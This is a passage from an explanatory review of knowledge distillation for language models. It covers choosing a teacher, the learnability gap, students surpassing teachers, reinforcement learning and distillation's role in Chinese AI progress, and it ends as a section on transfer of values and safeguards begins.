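| 1,000 random examples | 37.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 |
| 10,000 random examples | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 100,000 random examples | 42.5 | 67.5 | 59.8 |
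| 500,000 random examples | 48.3 | 72.3 | 61.9 |

Random examples worked about as well as the carefully selected ones, at least when they came from a good pool of questions. The first thousand examples, 0.2% of the data, produced between 37% and 63% of the total gain, depending on the benchmark. A format should be easy to learn from a thousand examples, but the student was still improving after 100,000, so it must have been learning something else by then.

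Gekhman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning does more than teach a format. They trained PaLM 2-S on facts it always got right and, separately, on facts it got right only some of the time. Training on the less certain facts worked better, even though the format was the same. On test questions that the original model had answered correctly only some of the time, accuracy was 69.9% with this training, compared with 60.1% after training on the certain facts. All of this knowledge came from pretraining, as the hypothesis predicts, but the choice of examples affected how well the model could use it.

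If fine-tuning only brings out reasoning abilities that a model already has, the original model should, given many attempts, sometimes solve the problems that the trained student solves reliably. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) made this comparison for on-policy distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, with 32 or 48 attempts per problem on three mathematics benchmarks. Distillation raised every student's average score for a single attempt, but this score did not exceed the share of problems that the same student had solved at least once before distillation on any of the benchmarks.

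Hu and colleagues' results may differ partly because their student wrote much longer answers than the base model. The base model solved 46.9% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts, while the student solved 61.2% in a single attempt. But the base model's answers averaged only 1,148 tokens, so eight of them together were shorter than one of the student's. The base model might have caught up with 32 or 48 attempts. It had a larger gap to close on the HMMT problems, where it solved 10.0% in eight attempts and the student solved 34.6% in one.

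A fairer comparison gives both models the same number of attempts. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the students' advantage after distillation shrank with more attempts on the two easier benchmarks, as the hypothesis predicts. On AIME 2026, the hardest of the three, the 4-billion-parameter student in thinking mode pulled clearly ahead of its pre-distillation version. Distillation seems to have enabled at least that student to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

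## Is the strongest model the best teacher?

The most capable model a developer can use is not always the best teacher, even if a student can learn ability as well as style. In on-policy distillation, a teacher with higher scores sometimes taught its student nothing, and students that train on written answers can have similar trouble.

### Twenty teachers for chat

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions. They fine-tuned five base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers. GPT judges compared the fine-tuned models' answers with GPT-4's on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

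Within a family, the larger teacher often produced the worse student. Gemma 2 9B taught better than Gemma 2 27B, and Llama 3.1 70B taught better than the 405-billion-parameter version. In a second test with different instructions, these were the average win rates of a student with 4 billion parameters:

| Teacher | Student's win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.2 |
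| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.6 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 |

The best teacher here is a large one, so small teachers aren't better as a rule. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 came last because it wrote shorter answers, which the judges rate lower. But it also came last on the AlpacaEval score that corrects for length, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

They attribute the pattern to compatibility between teacher and student, and propose a score that predicts a teacher's usefulness without any fine-tuning:

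compatibility-adjusted reward = r / (1 + β × L)

Here r is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, L is the untrained student's average loss on them, and β is 3. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5, and another's have a reward of 11 and a loss of 0.7. The result is 10/2.5, or 4.0, for the first teacher and 11/3.1, or about 3.5, for the second, so the developer should choose the first even though its answers are slightly worse.

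The ranking of teachers by this score had an average correlation of 0.889 with the ranking of their students. The reward alone reached 0.871, so adjusting for compatibility added very little. The choice of reward model mattered much more, since the other two tested reached only 0.80 and 0.57. The student's perplexity on the answers, another way of expressing its loss, reached 0.43 by itself. Compatibility may well matter, but the student's loss seems a poor measure of it.

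### Small students and long reasoning

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* looked at mathematics, where the student's size made a clear difference. The researchers trained ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to 7,500 problems. In one comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long reasoning traces and Qwen 2.5 32B wrote short solutions. In the other, the teachers were Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The Qwen students' average scores on five benchmarks were:

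| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and those with 7 billion or more did better with long traces. Among the Llama students, the change came between 3 and 8 billion. The researchers call this difference between small and large students the learnability gap. The evidence against large teachers is weaker than the evidence against long traces. One of the five benchmarks is a single AIME with 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.7 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's averages with the two teachers differ by about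 that much.

A student's size may matter partly because larger models know more. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size, and the researchers suggest that small students often lack the background knowledge to learn from a strong teacher.

The amount of training data matters too. *Through the Valley* (2025) found that models consistently got worse after training on 8,000 long traces, then recovered with more. A 14-billion-parameter student was well above its starting performance after 16,000 traces, while a 1.5-billion-parameter student needed 32,000 to get slightly above its own. The paper suggests that students may first copy the traces' wordy style and only later learn the reasoning. The learnability study used 7,500 examples, so part of the learnability gap may come from training on too few, although the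 smallest models still struggled to recover fully with more.

A developer who can't afford more data can mix long traces with short solutions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on a one-to-four mix averaged 45.9, better than with either kind alone. Mixing the large and small teachers' solutions in the same proportions gave an average of 45.8.

### A case where the strongest teacher won

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and had three teachers answer the same questions from an OpenThoughts collection:

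| Teacher | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 62.7 | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 67.7 | 50.0 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 53.1 |

The strongest teacher produced the best student on all three benchmarks, and Su and colleagues conclude that teacher quality is the bottleneck. Guha and colleagues had found QwQ-32B a better teacher than the older R1. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because QwQ-32B also beat the older R1 on AIME 2025 in Su and colleagues' comparison. The newer R1 is a stronger version of the same model, so a student that can learn from the older one can probably learn from the newer one too.

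A broader comparison, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), found no such order. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter student, but a weak teacher, Qwen3 4B, could also be ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter one. Neither size nor model family gave a simple rule for pairing teachers with students.

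### Choosing a teacher before training

Trying every teacher is expensive, since each one has to write a full training set and each set needs its own training run. Panigrahi and colleagues designed a score called GRACE that needs only a small sample of answers. It uses the student's gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, describing how a small change in that weight would change the loss on an answer. The procedure has four steps:

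1. Each candidate teacher answers 512 questions four times.
2. The program computes the untrained student's gradient for every answer, averaged over its tokens. It multiplies the result by the logarithm of the answer's length, because longer answers tend to have smaller average gradients, and compresses it to 512 numbers.
3. It divides the questions into ten groups and sets one aside. From the other nine, it works out which directions the gradients usually take and what share of them, λ, lies in each direction.
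4. It measures the gradients of the group it set aside, counting unusual directions more heavily. It repeats this for every group and averages the results.

If hⱼ is the part of a gradient that lies in direction j, one answer contributes

score = Σ hⱼ² / (λⱼ + a small constant)

Suppose there are only two directions, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Ignoring the constant, a gradient of size 1 in the common direction adds 1.1 to the score, while one of the same size in the rare direction adds 10. A low score is good because it means that the student needs only modest changes to fit the answers, and that few answers pull its weights in a direction the others don't support. An answer that does so is likely to teach the student something that only applies to that one question.

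Both parts are necessary. Judged by diversity alone, the best teacher for a small Llama student was the untrained student itself, whose answers varied widely because many were close to random. Training on them gave an accuracy of 4%.

Panigrahi and colleagues tested 15 teachers at several temperatures. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K, the GRACE score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the trained student's accuracy, compared with 0.44 for the student's loss and 0.11 for the teacher's own accuracy. The most accurate teacher, Llama 70B, produced a student that scored 44.5%, 7.7 points below the best student. The teacher chosen by GRACE score produced a student within 0.3 points of the best. On the harder MATH problems, the student from the teacher chosen by GRACE score was 3.9 points below the best, and the student from the most accurate teacher was 5.9 points below.

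The Llama student also learned better from a Qwen teacher than from any Llama teacher, whereas Xu and colleagues had found that students learned better from teachers in their own model family.

GRACE can fail when a teacher repeats itself, because its answers become easy to predict, which makes the gradients small and the score misleadingly good. Most of the tests were in mathematics, with students of 1 to 3 billion parameters and teachers that wrote short solutions. In a preliminary test on science questions, some teachers with very bad GRACE scores still produced strong students.

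Newer methods are simpler or evaluate individual answers. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each teacher rephrase the same questions and selects the teacher whose wording gives the student the lowest loss. Because the questions stay the same, differences in loss mostly reflect wording. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) shows the student part of a correct trace and counts how often the student can finish the problem from there. This tests more directly whether the student can use the teacher's reasoning, but it requires problems with checkable answers.

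### Why a stronger model's answers can do damage

Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a student worse than it was before. In May 2026, researchers fine-tuned several chat models on other models' answers to Alpaca's instructions. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on following instructions, but some did much worse on mathematics problems, which need long reasoning. Qwen models lost ability even when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

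The first of four explanations the researchers tested was that the student might be imitating a less capable teacher. Weak teachers did tend to cause more damage, but models stronger than the student also caused damage, so this can't be the full explanation. A regression also predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good.

The damage was only weakly related to the student's perplexity on the teacher's answers. This is evidence against a second possible explanation, that learning text that is improbable under the student model disturbs its weights. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were even less probable and did much less harm.

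Third, fine-tuning might simply add noise to the weights, in which case the student should get worse everywhere. To test this, the researchers used one label for examples in the student's own style and another for examples in the teacher's. After this training, the student did badly only when its prompt contained the teacher's label. (When they updated all the weights instead of a small added set, a 70-billion-parameter Llama student got worse with both labels.)

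Their preferred explanation is that the student adopts a style of reasoning it has never learned to use well. Qwen models, for example, normally structure their mathematics with headings and formulas, but stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A little further training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored its performance quickly, as did starting its solution with text from the original model. When the researchers trained Qwen3 models on answers without reasoning and then switched reasoning on, the models kept more of their ability.

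This is good evidence that the ability was still there, though "style" includes more than tone. Students trained on their own answers in a pirate's voice lost almost none of their ability, so an unusual tone does little harm. The damage probably comes from losing habits that help solve problems, such as writing out the steps in a certain order.

*TraceForge* (2026) supports the same conclusion. With the same questions and final answers, traces rewritten in a style familiar to the student gave results 3.7 and 7.1 points better than the teacher's own traces in two comparisons.

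A smaller learning rate also greatly reduces the loss of general ability, as Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets depends on how far fine-tuning moves its probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence. A smaller learning rate presumably helps by keeping that change small.

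### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

There is also a gap between teacher and student in pretraining, where a student can learn from a teacher's full token probabilities. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, replaced size with a more general quantity. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula of the form

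student's loss = teacher's loss + error in imitating the teacher

All losses are measured on ordinary text. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as good as a large one trained briefly. The imitation error shrinks if the student is larger or trains on more text, but it can grow as the teacher gets better. Suppose a better teacher's loss is 0.10 lower, but the imitation error is 0.12 higher. The student's loss is then 0.02 higher. Busbridge and colleagues describe this as a gap in the ability to learn, of which a difference in size is only one case.

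The formula also shows that distillation is a better use of compute than ordinary pretraining if the teacher already exists or will serve several students, and if the student's training compute is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary pretraining does just as well.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of 24 teachers, using a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the real next word. Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and less training than the student raised its average benchmark accuracy by 1.3%, provided the teacher's probabilities had a low weight. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, larger ones helped less. The gain was 4.3% with a teacher the student's size, 3.5% with 3.8 billion parameters and 2.8% with 8 billion.

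These are relative gains on an accuracy of about 40%, so the best and worst of those three teachers differ by only about 0.6 percentage points. Lu and Liu also describe the benchmark results as noisy. They agree with Busbridge and colleagues that the teacher's loss predicts how well the student does at modeling text like its training data, but found that it predicts performance on other text and on benchmarks less well.

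Neither study shows which model a developer should use to write the answers in an instruction file. In pretraining, a weak teacher's probabilities can help partly because the student also trains on the real text, which corrects the teacher's mistakes. A file of teacher answers normally includes nothing that would correct those mistakes.

### Making a teacher easier or harder to learn from

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, changed the gap deliberately. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning with the reward

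reward = task score − β × (distance from the original teacher) + η × (distance from a small model)

Both distances are KL divergences, and the small model stands in for future students. With η at −1, the teacher earns more by writing text that the small model finds likely. With η at +1, it earns more by moving away from the small model while still solving the task. The researchers then trained students by on-policy distillation. Accuracy on fairly hard mathematics problems was:

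| Model | Qwen3, 8B to 1.7B (%) | Gemma 3, 12B to 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Teacher made easier to learn from | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| Teacher made harder to learn from | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| Student before distillation | 52.6 | 41.3 |
| Student of the original teacher | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Student of the easier teacher | 61.5 | 52.3 |
| Student of the harder teacher | 21.5 | 16.5 |

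The two adjusted teachers' scores differ by about a point, but their students' scores differ by 36 to 40 points. The students of the harder teachers often reached a correct result, then started checking it unnecessarily and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same text, it kept the correct result 89% to 95% of the time.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the second setting to protect their models from copying. But these students learned from the teacher's probabilities, so the experiment doesn't establish that training on the written answers alone would harm a student as much.

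### When the gap is likely to hurt

For a student with at least 7 billion parameters and tens of thousands of reasoning traces to train on, the strongest available reasoning model is a sensible first choice of teacher, though a developer should compare it with a smaller one such as QwQ-32B. The strongest model is most likely to be a poor teacher for students with up to about 3 billion parameters that train on a few thousand long traces. These students should train on shorter solutions or a mixture of short and long ones.

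Training on another model's ordinary chat answers, however good, can replace the working habits of a student that already reasons well with less effective ones. A base model has fewer such habits to lose, which may be why Hu and colleagues' student gained so much from only 920 of DeepSeek-R1's answers. To protect a student that already reasons, the developer can lower the learning rate, mix in some of the student's own answers, or have the student rewrite the teacher's answers in its own words. The developer should also test the student on mathematics, even if the new data contain none, because MMLU and tests of following instructions mostly did not show the damage in the May 2026 experiments.

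Testing a teacher is cheap compared with generating a full dataset. GRACE needs 2,048 answers from each teacher at a given temperature. At 500 tokens each and the $50 per million tokens assumed earlier, that costs about $51 per teacher. GRACE has had little testing on chat, so a good reward model's average score is probably the better guide there. In either case, the developer should fine-tune the student on small datasets from the two or three best candidates before paying for a large one.

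## Can a student become better than its teacher?

A student that copies its teacher's distribution perfectly is exactly as good as the teacher. Let r(x, y) be the score that answer y earns on instruction x. A model's average score on x is

average score = Σ p(y | x) × r(x, y)

This formula depends only on the model's probabilities, so a student with the same probabilities as its teacher gets the same score. If the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, so does the student.

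Training on more teachers' answers isn't enough by itself for a student to beat the best teacher. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if several experts each answer an equal share of every kind of question, a student that fits all their answers perfectly scores the experts' average, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a student that draws its answers at random from the probabilities it has learned. To beat its teachers, a student has to depart from those probabilities in a way that favours better answers.

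### Averaging out errors

The simplest way for a student to do better than its teacher's sampled answers is to lower the student's temperature. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 4% of the time. A student with the same probabilities is also right 60% of the time when it samples from them. At temperature zero, it always gives its most probable answer, so it is right every time on that question.

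However, the student is only better than the teacher's randomly sampled answers. A developer with access to the teacher could get the same improvement by running it at temperature zero, without training anything. The improvement also depends on the teacher's errors being spread across different wrong answers. If the teacher gives the right answer 40% of the time and one popular misconception 45% of the time, a student at temperature zero will always give the misconception.

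A student trained on several teachers' answers can become better than any of them. For example, if three teachers answer the same three questions and each always gets a different one wrong, each teacher scores 67% at any temperature. In the combined training data, two of the three answers to every question are right, so a student that gives the most common answer scores 100%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were never given a board or the rules. They lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five tries. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

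At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of about 1450 to 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 450 higher is expected to take about 93% of the available points, so the first model was far better than any player whose games it had trained on. At temperature 1, it did not exceed the maximum rating of those players. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

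The third model didn't surpass the 1500-rated players it learned from. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. The stronger players' moves were also less varied in common positions, so there was less variation to average out.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, showed the same effect more strongly with invented facts. They simulated 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. GPT-2, fine-tuned on the simulated writers' texts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but about 20% at temperature 1.

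Real writers often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also studied writers who mostly stick to subjects they know. Suppose a legal and a medical teacher are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other, so both score 70% on an even mixture. If each wrote 90% of the answers in its own field, the student is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time, even at temperature 1. The student outscores both teachers because each teacher mostly answers questions in its own field. Developers who send each question to a specialist teacher use the same effect.

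A student may also combine facts from different teachers, even if no single teacher knows them all. For example, it may learn a person's country from one and that country's capital from another. In all these cases, though, the knowledge already existed among the teachers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues make the same reservation about their chess models, which they say offer no evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

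### Checking the answers

A checker can supply information that the teacher doesn't have. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a program removes every wrong answer, all the answers left in the file are right. A student that fits this file perfectly does better on those questions than the teacher does at any temperature, provided the teacher gets some of them wrong at temperature zero. The improvement comes from the answer key or software tests that the program uses.

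Students still have to answer new questions without an answer key, and filtering the teacher's answers has helped only a little with that. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, removing wrong mathematics answers didn't improve the student. Filtering also can't add a solution to a problem the teacher never solves.

A developer can also use the checker to train a student without a separate teacher. The developer trains the student on its own solutions that pass, has it try again, and repeats the process. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes this as a workable but computationally inefficient substitute for a stronger model's reasoning traces.

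### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning uses the checker more directly. After imitation, the student attempts problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on the result, not on the teacher's probabilities, so the objective doesn't penalize the student for surpassing the teacher.

Developers of the most capable models depend on this because they have no better model to copy. According to an article in the Hindustan Times, American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024.

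Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

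A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a single attempt on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers conclude that the training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

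By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Yue and colleagues attribute this to new reasoning patterns it learned from its teacher.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) disagrees about the cause. It compares DeepSeek's student with one trained only on the teacher's answers to questions the base model could already solve. It concludes that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve if it adds new knowledge, but not if it adds only new reasoning patterns. It also calls the comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning unfair, because reinforcement learning can draw only on what the model already has. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) instead credits habits such as trying several approaches and monitoring one's own reasoning.

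Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would change their result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites later work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what models could solve. The paper also reports progress beyond the base model with its own method, which orders problems by difficulty, measured by how often the model solves them in many attempts. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed therefore seems to be a weakness of particular training methods, not a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

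The dispute is about whether a student can exceed its base model, which is a different question from whether it can exceed its teacher. Suppose that after imitation the student solves a problem 5% of the time and the teacher solves it 50% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the student's rate to 90%, the student has surpassed the teacher on a single attempt, even though it could sometimes solve the problem before reinforcement learning.

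Distillation and reinforcement learning also work well together. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to use a limited supply of problems with known answers. One is to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on them by reinforcement learning. The other is to train an 8-billion-parameter teacher on them in the same way, then distil it into the student. The second scored higher, with 79.3% against 75.9% on MATH and 25.2% against 19.8% on AIME 2024. Distilling the same teacher before its reinforcement learning worked worse than either. A larger model probably finds more correct solutions, which the small student can then copy.

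### Going further than the teacher went

A teacher's own history can show which changes made it better. Suppose reinforcement learning turned a reference model into the teacher. Where the teacher gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model did, training presumably found that answer useful, and the student can exaggerate the change. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, built this into on-policy distillation. With q for the teacher and p_ref for the reference model, their ideal student satisfies, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

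log p(y | x) = log q(y | x) + (λ − 1) × (log q(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x))

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary distillation, and a higher value moves the student past the teacher. If a question has one good and one bad answer, and reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of giving the good one from 40% to 60%, then λ = 1.5 raises the student's to 69%. But if the training had lowered the teacher's probability from 60% to 40%, the student's would fall to 31%, so the method also amplifies changes that made the teacher worse.

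The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student and made its two teachers by training the same model with reinforcement learning, one in mathematics and one in coding. With λ above 1, a single student outperformed both teachers in their own fields, which none of the other methods they tested did consistently. The advantage over ordinary distillation also appeared when the teacher was much larger than the student, and it grew when the reference was an earlier version of the teacher. Using that reference requires a copy of the earlier version, which few developers outside the teacher's company have.

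### Weaker teachers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, used the difference between two small models to improve a larger one. They start from the student's original logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, and build an artificial teacher:

teacher's logits = student's original logits + α × (better small model's logits − worse small model's logits)

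The student then writes answers and trains on this teacher's grades, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. Traits common to the two small models cancel out, including many of their shared weaknesses.

For example, suppose there are two possible next tokens. The right one has a probability of 50% under the student, 30% under the worse small model and 60% under the better small model. Copying the better small model would raise the student's probability to 60%. With α at 1, the formula multiplies the student's probability for the right token by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and for the wrong token by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. After rescaling so that the two probabilities add up to 100%, the artificial teacher gives the right token 78%.

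The student was Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. The researchers tried three pairs of small models: a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after and before reinforcement learning, ordinary Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and one 4-billion-parameter model that saw either a correct or a wrong hint. Average scores on four mathematics and three coding benchmarks were:

| Model or training | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) |
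|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B model before reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| 4B specialist after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student, fine-tuned on specialist's answers | 45.7 | 59.7 |
| Student, ordinary on-policy distillation from specialist | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student, specialist minus its earlier version | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| Student, 4B model minus 0.6B model | 23.0 | 58.8 |
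| Student, correct hint minus wrong hint | 18.4 | 58.7 |

In mathematics, the student scored 3 points higher than the specialist, while both ordinary methods left it scoring lower than the specialist. The student also scored 56.5% on GPQA's science questions, compared with the specialist's 51.8%, although it had trained only on mathematics. In coding, it still scored slightly lower than the specialist.

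The specialist was smaller than the student but scored almost three times as high in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on the small model had produced most of the ability, and the method transferred it to the larger model and added a little. This is still useful because reinforcement learning takes less compute on a small model.

The pair of ordinary models is a stricter test. Both scored lower than the student at mathematics, at 14.9% and 1.7%, yet the difference between them raised the student's score by 6 points. Almost half of that gain came from one competition, HMMT November 2025, where the student went from 9.0% to 20.1%. The correct hints added less, and they required reference solutions, so the small model wasn't the only source of information.

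When α was small, the student did worse than with ordinary distillation, and when it was too large, performance fell again on most benchmarks. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. Part of the gain may also have come from ways of reasoning that the student already used with thinking mode on. Yu, Xu and colleagues say it is still unknown how much weak models can improve a stronger one before the gains stop.

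### What distillation contributes to Chinese models

Laboratories combine all these methods, so it is harder to tell what imitation contributes. In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased his reason as being that distilling Claude copies what Claude can already do, so it can keep narrowing the gap but is unlikely to let anyone surpass the leader. According to the Hindustan Times, Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind.

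This is a paraphrase of internal remarks, and there may have been another motive. According to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, The Information attributed the ban to fear of angering the White House. ByteDance had banned distillation from closed models since 2023, so the new rule extended an existing ban.

The Hindustan Times article says China is three to six months behind the US in AI, and quotes an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that this lag could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts the lag at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. The longer lag reflects the loss of other advantages besides distillation, such as published ideas and training data that become cheaper after a few months.

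ChinaTalk relies mainly on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank:

1. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should put them about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an estimate based partly on the models DeepSeek distilled from R1.

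Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore like having four times as many chips, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes it.

The third step is the weakest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also concludes that distillation may save several times the compute but probably not ten times. However, it too uses the R1 models as evidence, so its support is not fully independent, and it describes the evidence as patchy. Those models saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. At 3.25 months per doubling, a fourfold saving is worth 6.5 months and a hundredfold saving almost 22, so the time saved depends heavily on the benchmark. DeepSeek also had full access to R1, whereas companies that query Claude through an API don't have the same access to its reasoning.

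Estimates of the lag differ by nearly as much as the lag itself. Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. ChinaTalk cites a longer-run Epoch average of seven months for Chinese models, and its author would add two more because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while.

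Others think distillation matters much less. The researcher at Zyphra argues that distilled traces mostly give a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, and that the large gains come from training on its own attempts. DeepSeek's original R1 work showed that a model can learn to reason without such traces, though less efficiently. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* likewise doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, or that its effect is easy to express in months. Even a company with unlimited answers from Claude would still have to solve the hard problems in reinforcement learning, such as building varied training tasks that a model can't cheat on.

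Teachers can also help with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's February report, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against written criteria, so some of the reward came from the same source as the imitation data. Dividing progress into "distilled" and "homegrown" is hard when a single training run uses both.

Much of the rest is clearly Chinese work. The Hindustan Times article describes much of the country's progress as homegrown and notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the NeurIPS conference. Chinese laboratories have also developed techniques that American ones adopted. ChinaTalk accepts this but doubts that it explains the small gap, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and should make such discoveries at least as fast.

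The persistent lag doesn't prove Zhang's point either. With one sixteenth of the computing power, Chinese companies would probably trail even if distillation put no limit on how good a student model could become. Some models have reportedly surpassed their teachers. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because of distillation from Opus. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cites the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample to the claim that distilled models are always inferior.

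Recent restrictions could provide better evidence. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation advances Chinese models by half a year, they should fall noticeably further behind over the next few releases. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that the gap might grow to nine months. However, the United States tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, which makes the effect of the defences harder to measure.

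## Are the teacher's values and safeguards copied too?

Developers adopted teacher-written answers as a cheap substitute for human feedback, so they need to know which of the teacher's values a student model learns from them. In 2023 experiments, imitating ChatGPT made student models less toxic. Newer experiments show that student models can also pick up values from answers that have nothing to do with values, and sometimes lose safeguards they already had.

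### Values in answers to science questions

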